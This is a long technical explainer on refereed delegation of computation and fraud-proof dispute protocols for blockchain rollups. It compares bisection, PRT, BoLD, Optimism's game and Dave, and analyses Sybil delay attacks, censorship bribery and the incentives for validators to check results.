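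If one adversary controls both parties, they can return the same wrong answer, and the referee will accept it at step 1. The protocol's reliability therefore depends on how likely it is that at least one party is honest. Teutsch and Reitwießner consider it unrealistic to assume this in a large system open to the public, because few people would donate computing time to check other people's results, so they pay participants to check.

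### When a party stops answering

A party that is about to lose could stop replying, and without a deadline the referee would wait forever. Teutsch and Reitwießner set a time limit for every reply, and whoever misses it loses at once. Van den Hooff and colleagues also count a badly formatted answer as a loss, and limit the size of answers so that a server can't overwhelm the client with data.

Each deadline must give an honest party enough time to answer. In the run of $2^{40}$ steps, a party that kept no intermediate states must repeat half the run to answer the first question, which takes more than an hour and a half at the speed given above. The second question takes half as long, and by the twentieth the work is negligible, apart from hashing. With a short, uniform limit, honest parties would run out of time in the opening rounds and lose the dispute, so the referee must either allow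 more time at first or require the parties to store states along the way.

### The conditions behind the guarantee

Besides an honest party and a referee that applies the rules correctly, the protocol depends on four conditions.

- The machine must be deterministic. A program that reads the clock, draws random numbers from the hardware or depends on the order in which its threads finish can have several correct successors to one state. The referee would then convict an honest party whose run went another way. The processor that Nehab and Teixeira used is a software emulator, isolated from outside sources of randomness, which goes through the same states on any computer.
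- The parties and the referee must agree on the program and the input. If each party starts from a different $M_0$, the search has no common state to start from. A client that knows the program and input can compute $M_0$ itself. If the input is itself in dispute, for example because the parties received different data, the protocol cannot say which one the client meant.
- The hashes must be sound. If A can find a false state with the same hash as the true state 10, both parties will agree on that hash. A can then open it as the false state and apply the rule correctly from there, and its log will pass every check. Teutsch and Reitwießner, who describe a similar attack, note that for any fixed hash length, accidental collisions become likely in large enough tasks. With 256-bit hashes and $2^{40}$ states, the chance of one is about 1 in $10^{53}$. With 64-bit hashes, one would expect tens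 of thousands of colliding pairs. The opposite failure matters too. Every state must have exactly one valid hash, because otherwise two parties with identical states could build their trees differently, and the search would find a disagreement in which nobody had made an error.
- Replies must arrive in time. An honest party loses if its connection fails, or if someone blocks its messages until the deadline has passed. On a blockchain, the people who decide which messages to record would be able to do this.

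### From Quin to a single round

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum formulated the protocol for Turing machines and then adapted it to x86 processors. Their prototype, Quin, handles ordinary Windows programs and keeps a Merkle tree over each program's memory. They ran it on commercial cloud servers with various settings and judged it practical and efficient for both the servers and the client.

Van den Hooff and colleagues point out that a small change to the input changes the whole x86 computation, so a server must start over. They also note that a single dispute can take as long as the original run, which agrees with the estimate above. Teutsch and Reitwießner later arrived at the same search independently. In 2025, Canetti and colleagues reported in *Refereed Learning* that one of the protocols was in commercial use, in an application where it gives competing servers a reason to tell the truth.

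The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation*, also contains a protocol without any search, in which the client sends each server one message, each server sends one back, and the client decides. It works for shallow circuits. A circuit is a fixed network of simple gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each gate needs the result of the one before. Adding a million numbers takes 999,999 additions, but a circuit that adds them in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on, is only 20 additions deep. The protocol requires the circuit to have polynomial size and a depth of at most a fixed power of the logarithm of the input length. The circuit must also be regular enough for a machine with very little memory to work out its wiring.

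The method extends the arithmetization that Feige and Kilian used for refereed games, and a later technique by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. Roughly, it treats each layer of gates as a polynomial. It reduces a claim about the output layer to a claim about the layer below, and so on down to the input, which the client can check. The client's work therefore grows with the number of layers.

The protocol is statistically secure, meaning a dishonest server has only a small chance of success however much computing power it has. Bisection and the earlier one-round protocols for a single server lack this protection.

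The restriction to shallow circuits excludes most long programs. In a processor's trace, each state depends on the one before, so directly translating a trillion-step run produces a circuit at least a trillion gates deep. Some programs have a shallower equivalent, but nobody knows a general way to find one. Bisection works at any depth and needs one more round each time the run doubles in length.

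## Many claimants: committing to the whole history

An honest party wins every match under the two-party protocol, but nothing limits how many it must play. When anyone may post a result, one adversary can pose as hundreds of claimants (a Sybil attack). The honest party may then run out of time or money before it has beaten them all.

The problem became pressing with optimistic rollups. A rollup runs transactions outside a blockchain and posts only the results to it, and an optimistic rollup treats each result as correct unless somebody disputes it in time. The blockchain acts as the referee. Designers want anyone to be able to dispute a result, because otherwise users have to trust the permitted parties.

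### Losing on purpose

In a knockout tournament, the referee pairs the claimants and the winners meet in the next round, so an honest party needs only ten wins to get past a thousand opponents. Nehab and Teixeira explain that this fails if a claim consists of a final state hash, because a dishonest party can post the correct result and then lose its match deliberately.

Four claimants post results for the toy computation from the first section (double, add one, keep the last two digits), whose correct run goes from 7 to 23. Ann is honest and posts 23. Carl, Dora and Ed are one adversary under three names. Carl also posts 23, Dora posts 7 (the result of Firm B's false run), and Ed posts 40.

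In the first round, the referee happens to pair Ann with Carl and Dora with Ed. Ed gives up. Ann and Carl agree, so there is no step for the referee to check, and it sends one of them forward to represent both. It can't tell which of them is honest, and it picks Carl. In the final, Carl answers the referee's questions like this:

| Question | Carl | Dora | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 3 | 62 | 62 | 63 |
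| State 5 | 51 | 51 | 55 |
| State 6 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| State 7 (posted at the start) | 23 | 7 | 23 |

The search ends at step 7. Carl and Dora agree that state 6 is 3, and the rule turns 3 into 7, so Dora wins. The referee accepts a false result without Ann having played a match.

The referee could instead send Ann and Carl forward as a team. But when they name different midpoints, the referee has to find out which one to believe, which starts a new dispute inside the old one. Nehab and Teixeira note that, in the worst case, colluding team-mates could force an honest party to produce an access log for every step of the computation, and the referee might as well run the program itself.

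### One opponent at a time, or all at once

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum avoided the problem by having each claimant defend its own claim. In their sequential scheme, all claimants answer the referee's questions together. The search finds a step where all remaining parties agree on the state before it and at least two differ on the state after it. Each party sends its access log for that step, and the referee eliminates those whose logs do not lead to the state hash they claimed. The search repeats until all remaining parties claim the same final state. Carl can still lose on purpose, but he eliminates only himself. The scheme can be slow, because if every false claimant makes its error at a different step, each search may remove only one of them, and a thousand false claims can require a thousand disputes, one after another.

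In the parallel scheme, every party plays separate matches against everyone it disagrees with at the same time. One round is enough, but an honest party needs the computers and the money for all its matches at once. Honest parties cannot recognise each other, so each has to do this alone. Ten honest parties would play a thousand matches in total against a hundred dishonest ones.

Arbitrum, a rollup that uses the Ethereum blockchain as its referee, originally compromised by letting many matches run at once but limiting each party to one at a time. Each party also had to post a bond, a deposit that it lost if the referee ruled against it. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes how an adversary could have exploited this. Suppose Dora posts a false result, and Carl and Ed post the correct one. The adversary orders the messages on the blockchain so that Dora meets Carl first,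 then Ed, and only then Ann. Carl and Ed deliberately lose as slowly as the rules allow. A match can last two challenge periods. A challenge period, the time during which a result stays open to dispute, is about a week on Ethereum, so the three matches could take six weeks. With $N$ identities, the adversary can cause a delay of roughly $2N$ challenge periods at a cost of $N$ bonds. Because of this attack, Arbitrum let only a short list of approved parties take part.

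### Committing to every state

Carl could lose on purpose because a party that has committed only to a final state can invent the states before it. Nehab and Teixeira prevent this by requiring every claimant to post a computation hash, which is the root of a Merkle tree whose leaves are the hashes of all the states in the trace, in order. The claimant must also prove that the first leaf is the hash of the agreed starting state.

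The search now goes down two trees. At each level, each side sends the two hashes directly below the current node, and the referee checks that together they hash to the node it already holds. If the two sides' left-hand hashes differ, the search goes left, and otherwise it goes right. The toy computation has eight states, numbered 0 to 7, so its tree has eight leaves:

| Ann's and Dora's hashes for | Result | Search continues in |
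|---|---|---|
| States 0 to 3 | differ | states 0 to 3 |
| States 0 and 1 | match | states 2 and 3 |
| State 2 | match | state 3 |

Ann and Dora both have 31 at state 2, but at state 3 Ann has 63 and Dora has 62. An access log for that step decides the match.

Carl has posted the true history, so he has the same root as Ann. When the referee asks him for the two hashes below it, he can only give the true ones or a pair that does not hash to the root, because the hash function is collision resistant. The referee rejects a bad pair at once. If he stays silent, Ann answers instead, because the referee accepts a valid answer from anyone. If he posts the right final state with a false history, that history has a different root, so it counts as a separate claim, and Ann loses nothing when it fails.

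*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) describes the change as a shift from contests between players to contests between claims. People who have computed the same history can defend it together without trusting or contacting each other. If one goes offline, another can make the next move.

Like the history hashes of van den Hooff and colleagues, the tree search always finds the first difference, even when the traces later agree again. But this means a claimant with the correct result can still lose because of a wrong state earlier in the run.

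### Permissionless Refereed Tournaments

This commitment makes the knockout work. In Permissionless Refereed Tournaments (PRT), Nehab and Teixeira put all parties with the same computation hash into one team and match the teams against each other. A team that misses a deadline loses. In the example, Ann and Carl form one team and Dora and Ed each form their own, so two rounds settle the dispute. Against a million false claims, the honest team would play twenty matches.

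A complete computation hash is difficult to produce because it requires a state hash after every instruction, and updating the state's Merkle tree takes far longer than executing the instruction. For a run of 10.2 billion instructions, the leaves of the computation hash alone would fill 328 gigabytes.

Nehab and Teixeira therefore use a sparse computation hash, which records a state only once every so many steps, and narrow the dispute in stages. For the run of 10.2 billion instructions, they chose these intervals:

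| Stage | Steps between recorded states | States in each claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,777,216 | about 611 |
| 2 | 16,384 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 | 128 |
| 4 | 1 | 128 |

A stage-1 match narrows the teams' disagreement to the stretch between two neighbouring recorded states, 16.8 million steps apart. All members of both teams then post a finer hash of that stretch. This lets Carl share Ann's stage-1 claim and then post a false stage-2 claim. He cannot make Ann lose, because her own stage-2 claim competes alongside his. But the referee has to hold a stage-2 tournament to decide one stage-1 match, and each match in that tournament may require a stage-3 tournament.

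The 2022 paper puts the honest party's work in a dispute at the logarithm of the number of claimants, with or without stages. Alvarez and colleagues dispute this. After filling in details that the paper had left open, they calculated that $N$ false claims can prolong a tournament with $L$ levels to

$$\lceil \log_2 (1+N) \rceil^L$$

challenge periods. Eight false claims would cause a delay of four weeks with one level and sixteen weeks with two. With three levels, four false claims are enough for 27 weeks, and by their estimate the adversary would need fewer than 80 bonds. Nehab and colleagues have since accepted that the growth is a power of the logarithm and that the delays are large.

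### One honest machine against three hundred

Nehab and Teixeira tested the staged protocol with a single honest party. They made dishonest machines by wrapping their processor emulator in code that altered its state at a chosen step, and some of these machines also forged access logs.

The first test program checks the processor's addition instruction and takes 248 steps. The researchers tested it with 279 dishonest machines that tampered with memory, registers or instructions at different moments.

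The second program ran 10,248,000,888 instructions under Linux. It calculated the electricity bills of 100 households from a day of meter readings, which meant unpacking files, checking signatures and querying a database. There were 300 dishonest machines. One kind changed a household's readings before the signature check, which then failed. Another changed them just after the check, and a third altered the finished bill.

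The honest party won both times. In the second test, one processor core took 109 seconds to run the program and 250 seconds to run it and compute the stage-1 hash. The paper reports this as an overhead of 150%, but its times give about 130%. With eight cores doing the hashing, the total time fell to 163 seconds, an overhead of 50%. A match took about eight minutes, and the whole tournament took 128 minutes on one 48-core machine. Nehab and Teixeira estimate that it would have taken 72 minutes, or nine rounds of eight minutes, if each party had had its own core.

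These times show that the computation is practical. We can infer little from them about how long an adversary could delay the result, because the referee was an ordinary server program on the same machine and the estimate allows for just one match per round. On a blockchain, where an opponent may use up a week in every round, nine rounds could take nine weeks even without nested tournaments.

### BoLD: timers instead of matches

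Alvarez and colleagues at Offchain Labs designed BoLD to replace Arbitrum's original protocol. Parties again commit to a whole history, but there is no tournament. The referee handles all claims at once and accepts the one that has gone unopposed for long enough.

A claim in BoLD has two parts, a commitment to the history up to some state and a commitment to the stretch that follows. Two claims are rivals if they cover the same stretch and agree on everything before it but commit to different versions of it. Once a claim has a rival, anyone may split it by posting commitments to its two halves, which become new claims. When a disputed stretch is one step long, anyone may post a proof that the step is correct.

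Each claim has a timer that runs only while the claim has no rival. The referee calculates a total for each claim $v$ at time $t$:

$$\beta_v(t) = \lambda_v(t) + \min_w \beta_w(t)$$

Here $\lambda_v(t)$ is the time on the claim's own timer, and the minimum is over the claims $w$ that someone has split it into. If nobody has split it, the second term is zero. A proven step's total is infinite. The referee accepts the first full-history claim whose total reaches a threshold, which is seven days on Arbitrum One, Arbitrum's main network.

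Suppose Ann posts the true history of the toy computation, and Dora posts her false one two days later. Ann's claim has collected two days, and both timers now stop. Ann and Dora split their claims. Only the left halves are rivals, because the right halves continue different histories, so the timers on both right halves run. This doesn't help Dora, because her total is the smaller of her two halves' totals, and the timer on her left half is stopped. They keep splitting until the dispute reaches the step from 31. Ann proves that it leads to 63. Dora cannot prove that it leads to 62, so her timer for that step never runs again. None of the other pieces of Ann's claim has a rival, and after about five more days her total reaches seven.

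While Dora delays a reply, Ann's newest claims have no rival, so their timers keep running. A false claim's timer runs only while honest parties fail to respond. BoLD therefore ends every dispute within two challenge periods, however many false claims there are. For eight false claims and an adversary who also blocks honest messages as much as it can, Alvarez and colleagues give a time of two weeks for BoLD and five weeks for a one-level PRT.

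In exchange for this speed, the honest side has to answer every false claim, so its costs grow in proportion to their number. But Alvarez and colleagues prove that, apart from its opening claim, the honest side never has to split or prove more claims than the adversary splits.

A dispute on Arbitrum can span up to $2^{69}$ steps, so BoLD uses sparse hashes on three levels. According to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, the parties first find the block of transactions on which they disagree and then narrow the search within it. The timers carry over between levels, which preserves the two-period limit, but a party must post a new bond at each level. On Arbitrum One, posting a result requires a bond of 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency), and the two finer levels require 555 and 79 ETH.

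The bonds shrink this quickly because an adversary who posts a number of false claims at one level can force the honest side to post as many bonds at the next level down. With bonds of 3,600 ETH at one level and 555 ETH at the next, the adversary has to commit about 6.5 times as much as the honest side. Arbitrum gives a ratio of 6.46 after allowing for very high transaction fees. Alvarez and colleagues described a ratio of 10 as realistic in their 2024 paper. A ratio of 1,000 would require a bond of a million ETH.

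The referee returns the winners' bonds. Arbitrum also provides a contract through which strangers can pool money for a bond, so an honest party does not need 3,600 ETH of its own.

### Optimism: a bond on every move

The dispute game of Optimism, another Ethereum rollup, uses plain state hashes as claims and guards against deliberate losing in a different way. No claim belongs to a particular player, so anyone can answer any move, even one that already has an answer. If Carl defends the correct result with a false midpoint, Ann can post the true one as a separate answer, and the dispute about Carl's answer does not affect hers.

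Nobody has to hash a whole history, but every move requires a bond, whether a claim, a bisection or the final step. Carl pays for his false answer, and Ann has to put up money for each of her answers. As in BoLD, the honest side must defeat all false claims and defend the true one in parallel. This description comes from Nehab and colleagues, who work on the competing Cartesi system. In April 2024, Alvarez and colleagues wrote that they knew of no analysis establishing the security of the version Optimism had released.

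### Dave: small groups and a larger last step

Dave is Nehab and colleagues' successor to PRT. It keeps the tournament between claims but changes the size of a step and what happens to a losing claim.

A step in Dave consists of many processor instructions, enough that running it takes about as much computation as updating the state hash. This makes it practical for a party to record the state after every step, so the computation hash is dense and one level of tournament is enough. The referee could not carry out such a large step itself, so it requires a validity proof of that step instead. A party needs one proof per match and none while preparing its claim.

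The speed of proving limits how large a step can be. If a proof takes ten thousand times as long as the computation, a step that runs in a tenth of a second takes about 17 minutes to prove. If it takes a million times as long, the same step takes more than a day to prove, far longer than the two hours that Nehab and colleagues allow for all the moves in a match.

The referee divides the surviving claims into groups of, say, four, and each claim plays the other three at the same time. A claim that wins all its matches wins the group. The referee gives each of the others a demotion and, with the recommended settings, eliminates a claim at its 21st. The honest claim needs this leniency because it may lose a match when an adversary blocks its defenders' messages. Every match in PRT has to be long enough to outlast such blocking, but in Dave only the dispute as a whole does, so a round takes 18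 hours.

The referee always groups claims with similar numbers of demotions. If the adversary could choose the pairings, it would sacrifice half of its claims to keep the other half free of demotions, repeat this with the survivors, and delay the result by months.

Nehab and colleagues searched by computer for the adversary's best delaying strategy in tournaments of up to 4,096 claims, and then used that strategy to calculate delays for larger ones. Sixteen false claims hold up a result for about 22 days, a million for 35 and four billion for 43. They summarise this as two to five weeks, but if the adversary also uses all its power to block messages, a million claims cause a delay of 50 days. They have not proved that the strategy is the worst possible. Their proven limit for groups of $G$ claims and $K$ permitted demotions is

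$$13K + \log_G N + 2\sqrt{K \log_G N}$$

rounds. For a million claims, that is 312 rounds, or about 234 days. They also propose a variant that would cut the calculated delays almost in half, again without a proof.

### Outspending the honest side

The schemes differ mainly in how the honest side's costs and the delay grow with the number of false claims, $N$:

| Scheme | Claim | Who meets whom | Bonds | Honest side's cost | Delay |
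|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, sequential | final state | everyone together, one search after another | none | proportional to $N$ | proportional to $N$ |
| Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, parallel | final state | everyone against everyone | none | proportional to $N$ | one match |
| PRT, $L$ levels | sparse history | knockout between claims | one per claim at each level | power $L$ of $\log N$ | power $L$ of $\log N$ |
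| BoLD | sparse history | all claims at once | one per claim at each level | proportional to $N$ | at most two challenge periods |
| Optimism | final state | all claims at once | one per move | proportional to $N$ | grows little, as play is parallel |
| Dave | dense history of larger steps | small groups | one per claim | $\log N$ | $\log N$ |

Nehab and colleagues estimate what the honest side would need against an adversary who spends 3 million ETH:

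| Scheme | Honest bond (ETH) | Other honest outlay (ETH) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| PRT, one level | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| BoLD, one level | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

In Dave, 3 million ETH buys an attacker a million false claims. The honest side then plays three matches a round for 47 rounds, at about 0.05 ETH each.

Nehab and colleagues write that the honest side needs at least 13.4% of what the attacker is willing to lose in BoLD, and at least 51% in Optimism's game. The BoLD figure agrees with Arbitrum's own, but the percentage is misleading. At 6.46 to 1, the honest side spends 15.5% as much as the attacker, and the table's 461,539 ETH out of 3 million is about 15.4%. The 13.4% is 1 divided by 7.46, which is the honest side's share of the total spent by both. If Optimism's 51% is also a share of the total,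 the honest side would have to spend slightly more than the attacker. The 51% comes from an outside analysis that Nehab and colleagues cite, and neither Arbitrum nor Alvarez and colleagues give a figure to compare it with.

Both camps therefore accept nearly the same ratio for BoLD and disagree about how dangerous it is. Nehab and colleagues point out that an attacker with 6.5 times the honest side's funds could exhaust those funds and take everything held in the rollup, whereas in Dave the same attacker could only cause delay. Arbitrum replies that the honest side includes everyone with funds on the chain, who can pool their money and have a strong reason to do so. A much poorer attacker could also delay Dave, and Alvarez and colleagues consider a four-month dispute unacceptable in practice. Even a few weeks' delay holds up withdrawals from the rollup.

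Some of this conflict may not be permanent. Nehab and colleagues estimate that with Dave's larger steps and validity proofs, BoLD would need only one level, and the honest side's outlay would fall to 0.1% of the attacker's. The honest side would, however, have to produce many proofs at the same time. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) proposes a protocol that keeps the honest side's starting capital constant. Competing results first meet in a knockout. The survivor then faces the registered challengers in rounds that can grow in size, and pays for each round with bonds won in the previous one. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of challengers.

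## Deadlines, deposits and the motive to check

Every scheme for handling many claimants relies on at least one honest party taking part and answering in time. A company that hires two firms can require this by contract, but nobody hires the parties who check a rollup. They choose whether to take part, and that choice depends largely on the rules about deadlines, deposits and rewards.

### A contract as referee

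For a rollup on Ethereum, the referee is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold money and that all the chain's nodes run identically. It holds the bonds, collects both sides' moves, enforces the deadlines and runs the last disputed step itself. Once it accepts a result, users can withdraw money based on it. Ethereum also records the users' transactions in a fixed order, and a party called the proposer runs them and posts the hash of the resulting state.

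Yee, Song and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* that once the order of the transactions is recorded, the correct state is determined, even if nobody has computed it yet. The parties can therefore dispute only the resulting state, not the input.

A contract cannot detect a mistake by itself, so it accepts a false result if nobody objects in time.

### Why the challenge period lasts a week

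An objection counts only once it is in an Ethereum block, and the people who produce the blocks choose what goes into them. An attacker who controlled enough of the money staked on Ethereum could keep an honest party's moves out of every block. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Ethereum community expects such an attack to last seven days at most, because by then users would have moved to a copy of the chain without the attacker. The major rollups therefore chose a challenge period of about a week, although the computing in a dispute takes far less time. Honest users wait that long for their money even when nobody disputes anything.

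If each move had a one-week deadline, a dispute on OP Mainnet, Optimism's main network, could last 511 days, because the search there can go 73 levels deep. Rollups instead use something like a chess clock. Each side has a total time allowance, which runs down only when it is that side's turn. An attacker who can block messages for a limited time can use up at most that much of the honest side's allowance, whether they block one move for two days or 48 moves for an hour each.

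According to L2BEAT's *OP Mainnet*, a page on a site that monitors rollups, each side's clock in an Optimism dispute starts with three and a half days. Anyone may move for either side, so an attacker can play both and leave an honest party to inherit a clock with almost no time left. The contract therefore adds time to a nearly empty clock, usually three hours but more at two points in the search. On the longest path, these extensions can total 10 days and 3 hours. BoLD's timers serve the same purpose, and Arbitrum sets their window at 6.4 days, which its token holders can change by vote.

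A false result wins its game if it stays unopposed for 3.5 days, but an attacker might block messages for a week. According to Base, the version of Optimism's system that this rollup used until 2026 then added a further delay of 3.5 days. Optimism's appointed guardians can use such a delay to reject a wrong result, so users would depend on them if an attacker blocked messages for the full week.

A less drastic attack is to pay block producers to leave certain messages out. Berger and colleagues treat this as a bidding game. The defender has to get $N$ moves into $T$ blocks. In each block she offers a fee, and the attacker sees it and can match it to keep her move out. Whoever wins the block pays their own bid. If the defender has a budget of $D$, the attacker can stop her exactly when his budget is at least

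$$\frac{T-N+1}{N}\cdot D.$$

Suppose she needs two moves in ten blocks and has 10 ETH. She offers 5 ETH in each block until two moves get through. To stop her, the attacker has to win nine blocks at 5 ETH each, which costs 45 ETH. If he has that much, he can stop her by matching every offer up to 5 ETH and letting higher ones through, because she cannot afford two of those.

A week has about 50,400 Ethereum blocks. If the honest side needs 40 moves, an attacker needs about 1,260 times the honest side's budget to block them through bribery. If it needs 1,000 moves, the ratio falls to 49. An attacker can therefore make bribery cheaper by flooding the referee with false claims, which force the honest side to make more moves.

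The model assumes, in the attacker's favour, that he sees every offer and that all block producers take the highest payment. Berger and colleagues cite an estimate that about 2% instead follow Ethereum's default rule, which fills a block in order of fee per unit of computation. To keep a move out of one of those blocks, an attacker has to fill the block at the same rate, which costs 99 times the move's fee if the move takes up 1% of the block. A proposed change to Ethereum would let a committee put messages into a block, and the attacker's budget would have to grow almost in proportion to the committee's size.

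### What one honest party has to do

Designers often say that one honest party is enough to keep a rollup safe. According to *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), this party must run all the rollup's transactions itself, lock up a bond, and be ready to make every move in a dispute. It usually earns nothing while nobody cheats.

It also has to be able to pay the bonds. Posting a result on OP Mainnet requires a bond of only 0.08 ETH, but the bond rises by about 9.5% at each level of the search, and the bonds along one path to the bottom total 691 ETH.

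An honest party also needs the transaction data to check a result. OP Mainnet publishes all the necessary data on Ethereum, which keeps it for a limited time that L2BEAT judges long enough for a dispute. If a rollup's operator could withhold the transactions, an honest party could suspect that a result was wrong but could not recompute it.

A party that has the data also needs software that can produce the trace. Optimism's disputes used a software processor called Cannon, which had about 1.1 gigabytes of memory. In the 2024 post *Upgrade Proposal #10*, Mofi, an engineer at OP Labs, which develops Optimism's software, reported that Cannon had run out of memory on a test network and come close to the limit on the main one. An honest party with this problem might know the right answer and still lose the dispute.

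Finally, the party has to actually check the results. Validators are the parties that check a rollup's results, but *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) describes lazy validators that stay online and never rerun the transactions. They are hard to tell from diligent ones, because a diligent validator has nothing to send while all results are correct.

### When nobody cheats, checking does not pay

Economists would expect validators to stop checking when fraud is rare. Suppose that checking a result costs $1 and that catching a false one earns $1,000. If fewer than one result in a thousand is false, a checker loses money on average, and one who cares only about profit will stop. Once the checkers have stopped, cheating is safe. If cheating then becomes common, checking becomes profitable again, and fraud falls until checking is no longer profitable. Luu and co-authors described this problem,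 the verifier's dilemma, in 2015. People with large sums on a rollup have another reason to check, but each can hope that someone else is doing it.

Teutsch and Reitwießner's TrueBit gives people a reason to check results by planting errors. Occasionally, a random draw requires the Solver to post a wrong result on purpose, and only the Solver knows this at the time. When someone challenges the result, the Solver shows that the error was planted and keeps its deposit. The challenger collects a jackpot funded by a fee that task submitters pay.

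In the example, suppose that one result in a thousand contains a planted error and the jackpot is $10,000. A lone checker now earns $10 per result on average, at a cost of $1, even if nobody ever cheats. If $k$ checkers catch the same planted error, each receives the jackpot divided by $2^{k-1}$:

| Checkers | Each receives | Average profit per result | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $9.00 | $10,000 |
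| 2 | $5,000 | $4.00 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $2,500 | $1.50 | $7,500 |
| 4 | $1,250 | $0.25 | $5,000 |
| 5 | $625 | −$0.38 | $3,125 |

Dividing the jackpot so steeply discourages Sybil attacks, because a checker earns no more under two names than under one, and less under three. The steep division also means that a fifth checker would lose money, so the jackpot pays for at most four. The Solver knows which errors are planted, so it can challenge itself under another name and halve what an honest checker receives.

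### Rewards that a cheater can win back

The same trick works against ordinary dispute rewards. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) considers a proposer who posts a false result and also controls one of the challengers. The proposer can rush the dispute to completion through its own challenger and, if only the first successful challenger is rewarded, collect the reward itself. If the winner receives a share $\alpha$ of the deposit $D_P$, the proposer loses only $(1-\alpha)D_P$. Most rollups set $\alpha$ close to 1. Arbitrum guarantees the winner only 1%, so a cheater there would lose nearly the whole deposit, although Arbitrum's token holders may vote to pay the winner more. L2BEAT notes the problem on OP Mainnet, where the winner takes the loser's whole stake and one person can play both sides at almost no cost.

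A proposer who doesn't control any of the challengers' accounts could auction the right to finish first. A challenger who doesn't win the race gets nothing, so each will bid nearly the full reward. Suppose nine challengers value the reward at between 9.9 and 10 ETH, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. On average, the proposer recovers 9.98 ETH and the winner keeps 0.01 ETH, before the costs of taking part. Because a bidder wins only one auction in nine, bidding is worthwhile only if the winner's surplus is more than nine times those costs, not just greater than them, as Lee concludes. Careful challengers might therefore stay away, and the auction would fail.

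In both cases the false result still loses the dispute, but the penalty disappears, so a cheater can keep trying until a week when nobody checks. Lee suggests delaying rewards and having challengers submit sealed commitments before they reveal their challenges.

Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, asked whether any reward rule can ensure both that honest challengers do not lose money on average and that a cheater with accomplices loses at least a fraction $\eta$ of the deposit. If only one challenger can win, the answer depends on who decides the order of the challenges.

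- If the proposer sells priority, an accomplice can always outbid the honest challengers, because the coalition is paying itself.
- If block producers sell priority, competition drives the price up to the value of the reward, and nobody recovers the cost of having checked.
- If the order is random, the reward must be large enough to cover the checking costs of all $N$ challengers, which becomes impossible as $N$ grows.

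Splitting the reward among all successful challengers makes the order unimportant. Let $c$ be the highest cost that a challenger may face and $\phi$ the proportion of challengers who are accomplices. Both goals are then possible if the share $\alpha$ satisfies

$$\frac{Nc}{D_P} \le \alpha \le \min\left\{1, \frac{1-\eta}{\phi}\right\}.$$

Suppose the deposit is 100 ETH, checking and challenging cost each challenger up to 1 ETH, eight of the twenty challengers are the cheater's accomplices, and the coalition should lose at least 70 ETH. Splitting any share of the deposit from 20% to 75% equally among the challengers works. At 75%, each challenger receives 3.75 ETH, so the accomplices recover 30 ETH and the coalition loses 70 ETH. With 80 challengers and the same proportion of accomplices, no share works, because covering each challenger's costs takes at least 80% of the deposit and the upper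 limit is still 75%.

Lee and colleagues say this design avoids the difficulty with large numbers, but by their formula the deposit still has to grow in proportion to $N$. Its advantage is that it works when challengers can buy priority, as they can on most blockchains. BoLD and Dave both pay a single winner. Lee and colleagues' analysis treats a dispute as one move, so it may not hold for protocols with dozens of moves.

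### Testing validators, or paying them to run the program

Another approach gives validators a reason to run the transactions whether or not anyone cheats. In Lee's proposed attention test, the contract occasionally picks a validator at random after a proposer posts a state hash. The validator must quickly send the two hashes directly below the posted hash in the Merkle tree, or pay a penalty. The contract hashes the pair and compares the result with the posted hash. If they differ, either the proposer or the validator has the wrong state, and a dispute begins.

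Lee calculates that testing fewer than 1% of postings, with penalties under $1,000, can be enough to keep validators attentive and proposers honest. If 1% of postings are tested and the penalty is $1,000, a lazy validator loses an average of $1 per posting in a group of ten, but only ten cents in a group of a hundred, which may be less than the cost of checking. A lazy validator could also get the two hashes from someone else, since they total only 64 bytes.

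Anchuri and colleagues study schemes that pay a reward for running the transactions. A payment to each registered identity invites one operator to register many of them, which adds nothing to security. Suppose that running a node costs an operator $c$, each identity costs a further $d$, and a fixed reward $R$ is divided equally among all identities. For $A$ operators to take part with one identity each, two conditions must hold:

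- Each operator covers its costs, so $R/A \ge c + d$.
- No operator gains by adding a second identity, so $2R/(A+1) - R/A \le d$.

Together these give

$$A \le 1 + \frac{2d}{c}.$$

If a second identity costs almost nothing, a reward of any size supports only one independent operator. In *TRACE*, an earlier scheme that Anchuri and colleagues adapt, an operator must compute a separate proof, for each of its identities, that it knows a long list of values from the run. They measured the cost of an identity on Arbitrum One at $0.91 an hour. At that cost, the reward supports at most two operators, which implies that running a node costs between about $0.91 and $1.82 an hour, or roughly $8,000 to $16,000 a year.

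Making the list sixteen times longer raises the limit to 29 operators, but it gives each identity more work without checking anything new. Shrinking the reward once too many identities register supports 30 operators without the extra work. Neither method stops an operator from selling its list to others. Anchuri and colleagues rely on the argument that transferring the list would cost a buyer more than the reward is worth.

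### The record so far

Kalodner, Goldfeder and co-authors published Arbitrum's first design in 2018. Each program had a fixed group of managers, and any one of them could force a correct result by bisecting a dispute to a single instruction for the blockchain to check. The later rollup kept a list of approved validators until BoLD went live on Arbitrum One and its sister network Nova on 12 February 2025, as The Block reported in *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD on mainnet for permissionless validation*.

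The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization* reported that OP Mainnet had opened its disputes to everyone earlier, on 10 June 2024. Three outside audits found bugs in the referee and the software around it. One bug, according to Mofi, would have let an attacker defeat a correct result by presenting a trace that ran one block too far. Nobody had exploited the bugs, but within three months of the opening the Optimism Foundation switched to a fallback in which only one trusted proposer could post results. Withdrawals in progress had to start again, so a user who had waited six days faced thirteen in total. The developers planned to reopen the system on 11 September 2024, and according to L2BEAT anyone can now propose and challenge.

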